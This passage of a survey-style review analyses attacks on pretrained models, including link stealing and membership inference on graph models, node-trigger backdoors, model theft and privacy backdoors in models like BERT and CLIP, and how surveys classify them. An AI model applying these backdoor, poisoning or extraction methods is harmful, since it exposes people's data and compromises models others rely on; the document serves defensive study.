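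where each L is a number of tokens and κ is the cost per token. Suppose an ordinary request has 100 input tokens, 800 reasoning tokens and 300 answer tokens, while an attack has 100, 20,000 and 500. The attack costs about 17 times as much. A customer who pays per token bears that cost, but under a flat monthly fee the provider does, and as with model theft, an attacker can use several accounts.

The simplest defence is a limit on tokens or computing time per request. In the example, a limit of 4,000 reasoning tokens would reduce the attack from 17 times the computation of an ordinary request to about 4 times. The limit has to cover the reasoning, because most of the computation happens there rather than in the visible answer. It will also cut off some honest customers with hard problems, so a provider might combine a generous limit per request with a total limit per customer. Limiting the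 number of requests is less useful, since a single request of normal length can cause a great deal of computation.

Limits on output length also affect how researchers measure these attacks. *ThinkTrap* (2025) stops every output at 4,096 tokens, so if ordinary answers had 400 tokens, no attack could make them more than about 10 times longer. Tests of a real service should also record delays for other customers, because a long request can slow down everyone sharing the same machines.

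## Attacks on pretrained graph models

The nodes of a graph are connected, unlike the photographs in a training set, and a graph neural network computes each node's embedding partly from its neighbours' data. For example, a social network might have five people, with the friendships Ana–Ben, Ana–Chloe, Ben–Chloe, Chloe–Dev and Dev–Eva, and one attribute per person, their weekly hours of exercise. A very simple graph network would replace each person's hours with the average of their own hours and their friends' hours.

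| Person | Friends | Own number | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben, Chloe | 9 | 6 |
| Ben | Ana, Chloe | 3 | 6 |
| Chloe | Ana, Ben, Dev | 6 | 5 |
| Dev | Chloe, Eva | 2 | 3 |
| Eva | Dev | 1 | 1.5 |

The private information in such data may be a node (whether Eva is in the training data), an edge (whether she and Dev are friends) or a whole graph, such as a molecule that a drug company wants to keep secret. Removing a node has a wider effect than removing a photograph would, because it can change the results for other nodes. Without Eva, Dev's result would be 4 instead of 3, so his result contains information about her.

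### Stealing links

*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced link stealing, in which an attacker with black-box access tries to find out whether two nodes in the training graph are connected. The attack works because averaging makes neighbours' results more alike. In the example, friends' results differ by at most 2 and other pairs' by at least 3, so an attacker who guesses "friends" whenever the difference is below 2.5 gets all ten pairs right. The same approach would make mistakes on the original numbers, because Ben and Dev report 3 and 2 hours but aren't friends, while Ana and Ben report 9 and 3 and are.

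A model usually returns a list of class probabilities for each node, and the attacker compares two nodes' lists with a measure such as cosine similarity. He, Jia and their colleagues considered three kinds of extra knowledge: some nodes' attributes, some of the edges, and a different graph to train the attack on. An attacker may have or lack each one, which gives eight attacks. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) extended the idea to models that accept nodes they never trained on. The attacks worked even when the attacker sent the model each node without its neighbours, and across six datasets they beat the baseline attacks by an average of 7.23% in AUC. That margin matters more than the raw scores, since people with similar attributes are often connected anyway.

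In another version, the attacker changes one node's data and checks whether the other node's result changes. If Dev's number rises from 2 to 6, Chloe's result rises from 5 to 6 and Ana's stays the same. Lou, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRID* that this is unreliable in a live network, where a stranger who befriends Chloe during the test can cause a similar change in her result.

Most pairs of nodes in a large graph are unconnected, which makes stealing links in bulk much harder than the example suggests. Cora, a widely used citation graph, has 2,708 papers and 5,278 links among about 3.67 million possible pairs. If an attack found 90% of the links and wrongly flagged 5% of the other pairs, it would flag about 4,750 real links and 183,000 false ones, so only about 2.5% of its flags would be correct.

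GRID is a defence that adds noise to the model's outputs until those for connected nodes are no more alike than those for nodes a few steps apart. It only has to alter enough nodes that every edge has an altered node on at least one end. In the example, Ana, Chloe and Dev are enough. Lou and colleagues report that GRID cut the accuracy of link stealing to about 50%, the same as guessing, without changing any predicted label. Keeping the labels unchanged is of little use for a service that returns embeddings, because its customers use all the numbers and not just the largest. The noise also doesn't help once the model's weights are public.

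### Membership in models pretrained on several graphs

Developers of graph foundation models pretrain one encoder on graphs from several domains, such as citations and shopping. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Multi-domain Graph Pre-trained Model under Membership Inference Attacks*, first tested whether older attacks would work on these encoders. EncoderMI, one of those attacks, relies on image encoders giving altered copies of a training image unusually similar embeddings. The graph encoders showed no such pattern when the researchers added and deleted edges. Their attack, MGP-MIA, instead uses the relationships between a node's embedding and those of other nodes. It requires white-box access and a "shadow" graph from the same domain as the node being tested.

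1. Split the shadow graph into three parts.
2. Amplify the membership signal by making the model "unlearn" the first part. Earlier work had found that imprecise unlearning can make a model memorise its remaining data more strongly.
3. Continue pretraining the altered model on the second part, with a penalty for changing the most important weights. The attacker now has a model whose members (the second part) and non-members (the third) are known.
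4. For each of these nodes, compute the similarity of its embedding to several that pretraining should have pulled closer and several that it should have pushed away.
5. Train a small classifier to recognise members by these similarities, and apply it to the node in question in the original model.

If the model was pretrained to predict edges, the attacker would compare Dev with his friends Chloe and Eva, and with Ana and Ben, who aren't connected to him. A model trained on Dev might give similarities of 0.9 with his friends and 0.1 with the others, while a model that wasn't trained on him might give 0.7 and 0.3.

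The second step is odd. The attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the nodes to be unlearned, then trains the model towards the similarities

$$s_{\text{teacher}}=s_{\text{target}}-\lambda\,(s_{\text{target}}-s_{\text{copy}})$$

where s_target comes from the original model and s_copy from the copy. The experiments used λ = 1, and the right-hand side is then just s_copy. So the formula, as published, trains the model to resemble a copy that has had *more* practice on those nodes, which is hard to recognise as unlearning. Leaving the step out made the attack less accurate, so it does help, but perhaps not for the stated reason.

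The researchers pretrained four kinds of model on five public graphs, three of scientific papers (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed) and two of Amazon products (Photo and Computers). They used a random half of each graph for training and the other half as non-members.

| Model | Pretraining task | Lowest accuracy on the five graphs | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE | Predicting edges | 70.4% | 81.2% |
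| MDGPT | Predicting edges | 74.1% | 81.8% |
| GCOPE | Contrastive | 80.2% | 87.2% |
| SAMGPT | Contrastive | 91.3% | 99.9% |

The random split avoids the flaw that undermined WikiMIA, so these models clearly leak membership. It is less clear how useful the leak is to an attacker, because the paper reports accuracy and a related average but no true positive rate at a low false positive rate. Contrastive pretraining looks riskier than edge prediction, but there are only two models of each kind, so the difference could easily have another cause.

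### How edges change the risk

An attacker who queries a graph model also has to decide which edges to send. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (Khosla, 2026) measures how this choice affects membership inference on three common designs. Khosla trained the models with labels on a single graph rather than pretraining them. The attacker learned from the true membership of 10% to 80% of the nodes, far more than a real attacker would know, so the comparisons between settings are more informative than the absolute success rates.

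Suppose the training data contains only Ana, Ben and Chloe. If the attacker leaves out the Chloe–Dev friendship, which connects members to non-members, Chloe's result is 6, exactly as in training, and Dev's is 1.5. If the attacker includes it, their results are 5 and 3, which makes members and non-members harder to tell apart. Khosla found the same effect on Cora and on a graph of Wikipedia articles, where sending all the edges usually made the attack much less successful for two of the three designs. On PubMed, it didn't do so consistently.

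Sending no edges often widened the gap between the model's accuracy on training and test nodes, but made the attack less successful than keeping the groups apart. Developers can use that gap as a rough measure of privacy risk for image classifiers, but it may mislead them on graphs.

How well an attack works also depends on how the developer collected the training data. Researchers often recruit people through their contacts, a method called snowball sampling. Attacks generally did better on models trained on snowball samples than on models trained on random samples, probably because a snowball sample covers a few regions of the graph densely and misses others.

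Snowball sampling also undermines a common check on differential privacy. Auditors attack a model and compare the result with the guarantee's limit, assuming that members and non-members differ only in whether the model trained on them. But if the developer started from Ana and followed friendships, Eva could only have joined through Dev. Anyone who knows that Dev is not in the data can infer that Eva isn't either, without querying the model. Khosla proves that nodes are not interchangeable in general, even when the developer picks them at random and keeps only the edges between them. A successful attack therefore doesn't prove that the training broke its privacy guarantee.

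### Triggers made of nodes

A trigger in a graph is usually a few extra nodes that the attacker attaches to the target, such as fake accounts that befriend Eva. *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) presented CrossBA, the first backdoor designed to carry over from a pretrained graph encoder to tasks in other domains. In its tests, users froze the encoder and trained only a prompt, a small set of numbers added to the input. CrossBA moves the embeddings of all inputs with a trigger towards a single embedding, much as BadEncoder does for images. The attacker doesn't know which label a downstream model will give that embedding.

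*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) solved this with an attack called GFM-BA. It picks 500 widely spaced embeddings from the pretraining graphs and trains a small network to design a trigger for each. Each trigger is three connected nodes with identical attributes, chosen to resemble the target while moving its embedding to the selected one. Once a downstream system is running, the attacker tries several triggers and keeps one that produces the label they want. To survive fine-tuning, the triggers must also work when the attacker randomly disturbs the weights that fine-tuning is most likely to change.

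The tests used the same five graphs, with four for pretraining and the fifth as the new task, for which users had five labelled examples per class. These are average success rates:

| Model | CrossBA, any one label | GFM-BA, any one label | GFM-BA, label of the attacker's choice | CrossBA after edge removal | GFM-BA after edge removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCOPE | 90.8% | 97.5% | 88.5% | 63.3% | 100% |
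| SAMGPT | 96.8% | 100% | 100% | 67.7% | 87.7% |
| MDGPT | 90.4% | 99.5% | 97.4% | 50.1% | 86.8% |

Edge removal is a defence that deletes connections between nodes with very different attributes. It weakens CrossBA, which attaches the same trigger to every target even when their attributes don't match. Fine-tuning the encoder did little against either attack. On the three graphs tested, GFM-BA still succeeded at least 96% of the time and CrossBA at least 78%.

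GFM-BA, which Luo and colleagues call a backdoor, is closer to an adversarial example, because it leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and finds inputs that the encoder handles badly. This makes it more worrying in one respect, since anyone with the public weights and similar graphs could prepare the triggers without publishing a poisoned model and hoping that someone uses it. Comparing hashes or scanning the weights would not detect the attack.

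In *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors*, Xue, Lai and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a prompt that the attacker shares online for others to download. They attacked the published version of GraphCLIP, which matches graphs with written descriptions. The attacker uses a language model to rewrite the target node's text and attaches up to three nodes with texts taken from the graph itself. With five labelled examples per class on Cora, the attack succeeded 94.4% of the time with three added nodes and 84.4% with one. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell only from 70.7% to about 69%. Some of the attack's success may come from the rewriting alone, since it worked better when the new text already resembled text from the attacker's chosen category.

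### Stealing graph models

In *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) copied graph encoders using a contrastive loss like that of Cont-Steal, applied to nodes instead of images. The attacker also alters the graph given to the copy, which requires no extra queries. The method outperformed an earlier attack while using less than half as many queries. An attacker who knows people's profiles but not their friendships can start by connecting similar profiles and refine those connections during training.

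*GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of model theft. It runs 12 attacks and 12 defences on ten graphs with the same query budgets, and measures how often the copied model and the original agree on test nodes. At medium budgets, the best attacks exceeded 90% agreement on most graphs, and most attacks took a few minutes. Some attacks did nearly as well with invented graphs as with real data. The best attacks reached 77% agreement on a graph where neighbours usually have different labels, and roughly 75% to 82% on the largest graph, which has 169,343 papers in 40 categories.

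Defences did poorly. A defence that looks for suspicious queries cut the service's own accuracy on Cora to 40.2%, about half that of services with milder defences, so honest customers would suffer first. Watermarks mostly failed to carry over to stolen copies, as Sha and colleagues had seen with images. On the Computers graph, the owner could verify four kinds of watermark perfectly in the original model, but the average verification rates in stolen copies were 59.2%, 14.7%, 10.0% and 0%. Even 59.2% is useful evidence of theft only if independently trained models score much lower.

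GraphIP-Bench provides limited evidence about foundation models because its default targets are small networks, each trained for one task on one graph, with 16 numbers per node in the hidden layer. Podhajski and colleagues attack encoders, which is closer to stealing a pretrained model, but they assume that the attacker's graph comes from the same dataset as the training graph.

### Random damage and deliberate changes

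In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods on 25 graphs for five kinds of reliability: damaged inputs, data unlike the training data, rare classes, fairness between groups of nodes, and whether explanations of a prediction point to edges that affect it. To damage the inputs, they added strong random noise to the attributes or deleted half the edges at random. The table gives the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, on four graphs.

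| Method | Training | Noisy attributes | Half the edges deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | For one task | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| UniGraph2 | Pretrained on many graphs | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| GIT | Pretrained on many graphs | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| OFA | Pretrained on many graphs | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| DeepWalk | Uses edges only | Not applicable | 9.6 |

Pretraining on many graphs clearly didn't make these models more robust to attacks, but it did help when the test papers were newer than the training papers. When the methods were trained on papers from up to 2010 and tested on papers from 2017 onwards, OFA lost the least accuracy, though it still lost 9.6 points.

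Guo and colleagues left privacy and deliberate attacks out of their benchmark, and random damage is a poor substitute for an attacker. An attacker who may change at most b edges looks for a new set of edges A′ such that

$$F_v(A',X)\neq y_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad |A'\,\triangle\,A|\le b$$

where F_v is the model's prediction for node v, y_v the correct label, X the attributes, and A′ △ A the set of edges added or deleted. Suppose the model labels people "active" if their result is at least 4, and the attacker wants to change Dev's label with one deletion. Ending his friendship with Eva raises his result from 3 to 4 and does it. None of the other four deletions would, so random deletion succeeds one time in five and the attacker every time. People with few friends are the easiest targets, because a single fake friend supplies a third of Eva's average but only a fifth of Chloe's.

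### From benchmark graphs to deployed systems

The models in these experiments are tiny compared with language and image models. The five graphs behind MGP-MIA have 47,154 nodes in total, and the models trained on half of them. GraphCLIP, the only published foundation model among the targets described here, took 56 processor-hours to train (7 hours on 8 graphics processors), compared with about 256,000 for CLIP. Image and language models generally memorise less of each item as their training data grows, so MGP-MIA's accuracy would probably fall on a much larger graph, but nobody has measured by how much. I expect the triggers to lose less of their effectiveness, since attacks on CLIP show that scale alone doesn't remove this kind of weakness.

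Both papers by Luo, Sun and colleagues also use the Cora dataset, as do those of Khosla, Xue and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues, so their results are less independent than one might assume from the number of papers. Using public graphs also makes it easy for researchers to give the attacker a similar graph to practise on. A bank's payment records have no public equivalent, and an outsider would struggle to find a good substitute.

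How practical these attacks are depends on what the attacker can access. MGP-MIA needs the model's weights, which a bank has no reason to publish. Developers do publish encoders for molecules, but there the secret is usually a whole molecule, and MGP-MIA tests single nodes. Trigger attacks are most realistic where anyone can add nodes and see the result. Luo and colleagues give the examples of fake shoppers who influence a shop's recommendations and dummy papers that cite a target paper to raise its ranking. A shop can make this harder by checking new accounts and limiting their influence at first. Trigger attacks are less realistic for molecules, because an outsider can't attach three extra atoms to a molecule in another company's database.

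## How surveys classify the attacks

Surveys classify these attacks by different criteria: what an attack harms, what the attacker changes, when it happens, which way the harm flows between data and models, or what kind of model it targets. The choice affects what a reader finds. For example, someone looking up risks to patient records may never open a chapter on tampered weights, even though one of those risks belongs there.

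### By harm, or by what the attacker changes

Jia and colleagues group ten problems by the type of harm. Six concern confidentiality. Four of these involve the pretraining data: tracing whether a developer used someone's data, membership inference, reconstructing training samples, and inferring sensitive attributes. The other two involve theft of the encoder's weights or hyperparameters (design and training settings). They divide confidentiality this way because both the dataset and the encoder can be valuable property, and because people have an interest in how companies use their data. The three integrity problems are poisoning (during training), adversarial examples (during use), and backdoors, which involve both stages. Resource depletion is the only availability problem.

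This makes it easy to see who is harmed and what they lose. Data tracing and membership inference can use the same technique, but a person uses data tracing to check on a company, while an attacker uses membership inference to spy on the company's data. It is harder to see what an attack requires, because poisoning includes both planting a document on the web and tampering with the training process, and far more people can plant a document.

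Yang and colleagues (2024) instead classify attacks by how the model differs before and after the attack, and by what the attacker must be able to change. Their "No-Change" group contains model theft and membership inference. "Input-Change" includes adversarial examples, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and prompt injection (text that overrides a system's instructions). "Model-Change" includes data poisoning and backdoors placed in the weights. They sort defences into the same three groups.

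Classifying attacks this way helps a defender see what evidence to expect. A No-Change attack leaves the model working normally, so protection has to be in place beforehand. An Input-Change attack leaves a suspicious input that a filter might catch, and a Model-Change attack leaves altered weights.

The groups show the attacker's purpose less clearly, and membership inference, backdoors and jailbreaks each appear in two of the three. The first two groups are also hard to separate, because every query is an input. EncoderMI is in the No-Change group, although its attacker crops and recolours each image before sending it. Extracting text from GPT-2 is in the Input-Change group, although the attacker writes new prompts rather than altering anyone else's.

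### By stage

In *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) divide a model's life into five scenarios: pretraining, fine-tuning, retrieval systems (which look up documents and add them to the prompt), deployment, and agents. They argue that dividing it into only training and use is too coarse for large language models, and that surveys organised by method overlook the threats peculiar to these models. For each scenario, they list who might be malicious. In pretraining, for example, contributors can supply harmful text, developers can plant a backdoor before release, and users who download the weights can attack with white-box access.

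A reader can therefore quickly see whom to distrust at each stage. But the same attack may appear in several places. Jailbreaks appear under retrieval, deployment and agents, so a reader needs to do some work to find out whether a defence described in one scenario also helps in another.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, use eight stages:

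1. data collection
2. pretraining
3. post-training alignment, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests
4. packaging and supply chain
5. retrieval and memory
6. prompting and inference
7. use of tools and agents
8. deployment and maintenance

Their reason is that a developer can't tell from an attack's name where to intervene. "Poisoning" can mean corrupting pretraining text, examples of good answers, a company's document collection, an agent's memory or the description of a tool. Different teams usually look after these, and a filter on web text doesn't protect an agent's memory.

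They also extend the usual three security properties to eight by adding safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and "agency control", which means keeping an agent within the authority its user gave it. Privacy and confidentiality overlap almost completely in their table of attacks. Model theft is the only attack marked as a breach of confidentiality but not of privacy, because it exposes a company's secret rather than a person's. Having so many properties also makes the table less useful for deciding what to protect first. For example, it reasonably marks supply-chain compromise as harming seven of the eight.

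*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses a still finer scheme, with four layers and 32 stages. Its explicit rule is that two operations belong to the same stage if similar attackers threaten them, they expose similar files or data, and people get access to them in similar ways. Thirteen of the stages cover security concerns that earlier models did not separate.

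Packaging a model and signing it are therefore separate stages. A signature is a code that lets users check who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. If someone tampers with a model before its developer signs it, the tampered file gets a valid signature, but tampering afterwards makes the check fail. A scheme that combines the two stages doesn't show whether an attack happened before or after signing. But the more stages a scheme has, the more of them a single attack is likely to involve.

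### By direction, by model and by field

Wang and Luan classify attacks by direction, such as from data to model or from model to data. They criticize most surveys for treating each attack in isolation, because a weakness in the data can damage a model and a weak model can expose data.

| Direction | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Data to data | Decrypting protected data, removing watermarks |
| Data to model | Poisoning, harmful fine-tuning, jailbreaks |
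| Model to data | Model inversion, membership inference, training data extraction |
| Model to model | Model theft |

Classifying attacks by direction makes it easy to see how one can lead to another. For example, someone who steals a copy of a model (model-to-model) can study it at leisure to recover training data (model-to-data).

The categories are less good at showing what an attacker has to do. Data-to-model attacks include both poisoning, which changes the weights, and jailbreaks, which don't. The data-to-data group is an odd fit for a survey of models, since ordinary image compression can sometimes remove a watermark without a model. Classical adversarial examples are not a main category because Wang and Luan consider them well covered elsewhere.

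Ma and colleagues organise *Safety at Scale* by kind of model, with chapters on vision models, language models, image-and-text encoders such as CLIP, chat models that accept images, diffusion models, and agents. They review attacks and defences for these models, along with the datasets and benchmarks researchers use. This structure is convenient for a developer who works with one kind of model, but less so for a reader tracing a fault from one kind to another. For example, an adversarial image that misleads the chat model LLaVA may exploit a weakness in CLIP, which a different chapter covers.

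Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, treat security and privacy as separate fields, alongside seven others such as fairness, hallucination and explainability. They aim to show how these concerns interact in models used as their developers intended. Their security chapter covers threats and safer deployment, while their privacy chapter starts from how developers can respect people's rights when collecting data on a large scale. This starting point makes it clear that a developer can violate someone's privacy without any attacker. However, the split also means that a leak caused by tampering is covered separately from the tampering itself, although a later section discusses how security and privacy overlap.

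NIST's 2025 guide by Vassilev and colleagues, the official counterpart to these surveys, is meant to give people who write standards and manage AI systems a common vocabulary. It classifies each attack by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative models, the goals are to disrupt availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse.

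The guide can therefore record that two attacks share a goal but need different access. It counts stealing a model as a privacy attack, which makes the distinction between personal and commercial secrets harder to see. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say the guide covers privacy fully but supply chains only partially.

### One attack in every scheme

Privacy backdoors, which are pretrained weights altered to leak a later user's fine-tuning data, are hard to classify under any of these schemes. Feng and Tramèr describe the attack both as a shift from integrity attacks to privacy attacks and as a supply-chain attack. The attacker tampers with a model, but the victim is a later user whose data was not involved at the time.

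| Sorted by | Where the altered weights belong | Where the leaked data belongs | Must it be split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (ten problems) | Integrity, as poisoning of the training process | Confidentiality, but none of the six problems covers a later user's data | Yes |
| What the attacker changes | Model-Change | Model-Change, though the survey lists no privacy attack there | No |
| Five scenarios | Pretraining, as a security risk from a malicious developer | Fine-tuning | Yes |
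| Eight stages | Packaging and supply chain | The same stage, with privacy as one of the harms | No |
| Direction of harm | No direction fits someone who edits weights by hand | Model to data | Yes |
| Kind of model | The chapter on the model concerned | The same chapter | No, but it belongs in several chapters |
| Security and privacy as fields | Security | Privacy | Yes |
| NIST's attributes | Capability: control over the model | Goal: compromising privacy | No |

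Readers may not recognise privacy backdoors in a survey's classification even when it has a single category for them. The table of threat models in the 2024 survey by Yang and colleagues lists two goals, hijacking the model and stealing it, but not stealing a user's data. Yang and colleagues also argue that Model-Change attacks are especially serious for pretrained models because users often leave the weights frozen, whereas retraining would weaken the attack. That is reasonable for a backdoor that changes a label, but a privacy backdoor works only if the user retrains the model.

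The five-scenario survey by Wang and colleagues has a different gap, which is that it does not discuss privacy separately under fine-tuning because it considers the risks the same as in pretraining and deployment. At the fine-tuning stage, it considers attacks by people who contribute bad data and by outside firms that train a model for the user. An outside firm already receives the user's data, so it does not need a backdoor to get it. But a developer can plant a privacy backdoor in a model months before the user fine-tunes it, which puts the data at risk even if the user trains on a private computer and shows the data to nobody.

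The name of an attack can also mislead. In Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's table of harms, poisoning and backdoors affect integrity, safety and fairness, while supply-chain compromise also affects privacy. A reader who looks up a "privacy backdoor" under backdoors would find no mark for privacy. The table isn't wrong, since it marks only frequent, primary effects, but it is easy to misread. Their deployment advice is similarly divided, with data audits and privacy tests recommended for fine-tuned models and signed weights for distributing open models, although a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model needs both sets of measures.

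Splitting the attack is less of a problem for Wang and Luan, because they set out to show how attacks connect. The user's data enters the model during fine-tuning and the attacker then extracts it, so the attack follows a path from data to model and back to data. Their classification leaves out only the first step, in which the attacker edits the model, because the model-to-model group contains only model theft.

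Privacy backdoors have worked in BERT, GPT-Neo, CLIP and an image model. The attack would therefore belong in the *Safety at Scale* chapters on vision models, language models and image-and-text encoders, even though the weakness lies in how people share weights rather than in any one kind of model.

These divisions affect which defences a reader considers. Someone who reads only the privacy literature might remove names from the fine-tuning data and choose a loose differential privacy guarantee, which gives little protection if the weights are malicious. Someone who reads only the backdoor literature might scan for a trigger phrase that doesn't exist. Wen and colleagues conclude that users may have to check pretrained models at least as thoroughly as any other part of their training process, which neither reader would have done.

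Describing an attack by several attributes avoids most of the problems of putting it in a single category. Besides their eight stages, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang record which property an attack harms, what access the attacker has, how the attack works and the type of defence, and they don't treat the names of attacks as mutually exclusive. A privacy backdoor would then be a supply-chain attack on privacy that works through altered weights, and a reader could look for defences under any of those terms. The description is longer, though, and a survey author still has to choose a chapter for the attack.

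### Extraction, inversion and reconstruction

The surveys also use different names for the same attack. Carlini and colleagues recovered names and phone numbers from GPT-2. Jia and colleagues call this "reconstruction" or "model inversion", which they treat as equivalent terms, while Wang and colleagues call it data extraction. The 2024 survey by Yang and colleagues puts it under membership inference, perhaps because the attack used membership scores to decide which outputs to check. Wang and Luan define membership inference and extraction separately but still list extraction as a kind of membership inference. Merging the two obscures that an attacker can succeed at one and fail at the other.

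Model inversion is different again. The attacker chooses an output y* and searches for an input x that makes the model f produce it. In the notation of Wang and Luan, slightly simplified, the result is

$$\hat x=\arg\min_x\big[\mathcal L(f(x),y^*)+\lambda R(x)\big]$$

where the loss measures how far the model's output is from y*, R penalises unrealistic inputs, and λ sets how much realism counts. With a face-recognition model, y* might be the name of an employee, and the search would produce a face that the model confidently recognises as hers. That face may combine features of many photographs without matching any of them. It can still be a serious invasion of privacy, but it doesn't show that the model has memorised a particular picture. If "inversion" also covers extraction, a reader can't tell which of the two an experiment demonstrated.

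"Reconstruction" has the widest range of meanings. Wang and colleagues use it for recovering a user's prompt from an embedding or an output. In their discussion of federated learning, where several organisations train one model by exchanging updates instead of data, they also use it for recovering training data from those updates. The two attacks need different defences because the model may never have trained on the prompt.

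The following definitions keep the attacks apart:

| Term | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker gets | Is the result a training item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | An item | A judgement on whether the model trained on it | The attacker already has the item |
| Data extraction | Access to the model's outputs | A text or image | Yes |
| Model inversion | A model and a chosen output | An input that fits the output | Not necessarily |
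| Embedding inversion | An embedding | The input it came from, or an approximation | Not necessarily |
| Model theft | Queries, or access to the weight file | The model's abilities, settings or weights | No |

"Reconstruction" is still useful as a general word if the writer says what the attacker recovers and from where. For example, Feng and Tramèr reconstruct fine-tuning data from weights. They also call this data extraction, but their attacker has white-box access and reads the data from the weights without needing the model to output it.

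"Extraction" can refer to data or to a model, and even "model extraction" covers several results. The 2024 survey by Yang and colleagues defines model extraction as building a substitute that performs like the original, but it also includes recovering a language model's last layer, which yields exact weights but no working substitute. Wang and colleagues also include attacks that reveal how a service chooses its next token. "Model theft" avoids the confusion with data, but writers still have to specify whether the attacker copied abilities, weights or settings.

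Surveys disagree less sharply about how poisoning relates to backdoors. Wang and Luan treat a backdoor as a targeted form of data poisoning. Yang and colleagues distinguish the two by how much the attacker controls, since a poisoner can alter only a small part of the data and cannot influence how training proceeds. A planted web page that teaches a model to obey a trigger is therefore a backdoor by the first definition and poisoning by the second. The simplest solution is to use "poisoning" for the method and "backdoor" for the result, which makes this attack both. "Backdoor" fits privacy backdoors less well, because they need no trigger phrase.

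Even the term "white-box" varies in meaning between surveys. Yang and colleagues use it in NIST's strict sense, which includes knowledge of the training data, while Wang and colleagues apply it to any attacker who has downloaded the weights.

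## What surveys cover for text, image and graph models, and what has changed since

*A Comprehensive Survey on Pretrained Foundation Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) has a chapter each on models for text, images and graphs. Its section on security and privacy is far shorter, at less than two of the 42 pages before the appendices. That section covers adversarial samples, model defects, backdoors, defences and the recovery of training data, and nearly all its examples come from text.

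Zhou and colleagues use "model defects" to mean weaknesses that nobody planted. BERT, for instance, relied on accidental patterns in the dataset for a reasoning task, and its performance fell sharply when researchers removed those patterns. The defences include a second classifier that checks for abnormal inputs, and a "slicing" technique that is meant to pass on a pretrained model's useful knowledge without its faults.

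On security and privacy, Zhou and colleagues give images a few sentences, one of them muddled. They write that people hardly notice a one-pixel change but "the neural network can identify the modified image", although such a change is meant to make the network misidentify it. They mention graphs only in a list of fields that use pretrained models. They omit membership inference and model theft, although researchers had published both kinds of attack well before 2023.

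### Coverage by attack and kind of data

The table compares that section with the chapters on attacks in three other surveys. "Yes" means the survey describes at least one attack on a pretrained model for that kind of data, including what the attacker does or gains. "Mention" means the survey only names the attack, describes it only for ordinary models, discusses it only in general terms that apply to all the models it covers, or points out that nobody had studied it. "No" means none of these. The table classifies attacks by what they do, so extracting text from GPT-2 counts as data extraction even where a survey calls it membership inference.

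| Attack | Data | Jia and colleagues, 2021 | Zhou and colleagues, 2023 | Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Wang and Luan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Text | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| | Images | Yes | No | Yes | Mention |
| | Graphs | Mention | No | No | Mention |
| Data extraction | Text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Images | Mention | Mention | No | Yes |
| | Graphs | Mention | Mention | No | Mention |
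| Model theft | Text | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| | Images | Mention | No | Yes | Mention |
| | Graphs | Mention | No | No | Mention |
| Data poisoning | Text | Mention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Images | Yes | No | Yes | Mention |
| | Graphs | Mention | No | No | Mention |
| Backdoor | Text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Images | Yes | Mention | Yes | Mention |
| | Graphs | Mention | Mention | No | Mention |
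| Adversarial example | Text | Mention | Yes | Yes | Mention |
| | Images | Mention | Mention | Yes | Yes |
| | Graphs | Mention | Mention | No | Mention |

Text gets 19 of its 24 possible "Yes" marks, images get 10 and graphs get none. A single sentence is enough for a "Yes", so the table doesn't measure how thoroughly a survey covers a topic. Some marks are also debatable. For example, Wang and Luan deliberately exclude classical adversarial examples, and get a "Yes" for images only because their discussion of jailbreaks describes how slight changes to pictures got past the face and toxicity detectors of Google's chatbot Bard.

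The surveys barely cover attacks on graph models, for several reasons. Jia and colleagues knew of attacks on ordinary graph networks, such as a backdoor triggered by a chosen subgraph, but of no backdoor in a pretrained graph encoder. Wang and Luan promise in their abstract to cover graphs, but their chapters on attacks mention them in only a few clauses, for example that an attacker can poison a graph by adding nodes or edges. The 2024 survey by Yang and colleagues covers text models, image models and combinations of the two. The 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues covers four classes of model, which process text, images, video and audio.

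Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) review graph foundation models at length, with literature up to 1 April 2025, but none of their chapters or section headings concerns security or privacy. They do call for better measures of robustness and trustworthiness. When they discuss robustness as a problem for theory, they mean robustness to shifts in the data rather than to attacks. They compare their work with ten earlier reviews, which by their account concern architectures, pretraining, transfer between graphs, recommender systems or combinations with language models.

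Attacks on graph models already existed by then. CrossBA, the backdoor that carries over from a graph encoder to other domains, dates from 2024. A developer who uses such a survey to choose a graph model can learn how well the model adapts to new tasks, but has to find the attacks in individual papers.

### Four statements and the later evidence

Zhou and colleagues write that larger models are more vulnerable to data extraction because their many parameters make it easy to memorise private information. The 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues also links memorisation to scale. Later experiments such as *Hubble* support this for extraction when the training data stay the same. However, a larger training set has the opposite effect, and developers usually enlarge the model and the training set together. The claim is also too broad for leakage in general, since the success of LiRA, a membership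 inference attack, varied irregularly with model size.

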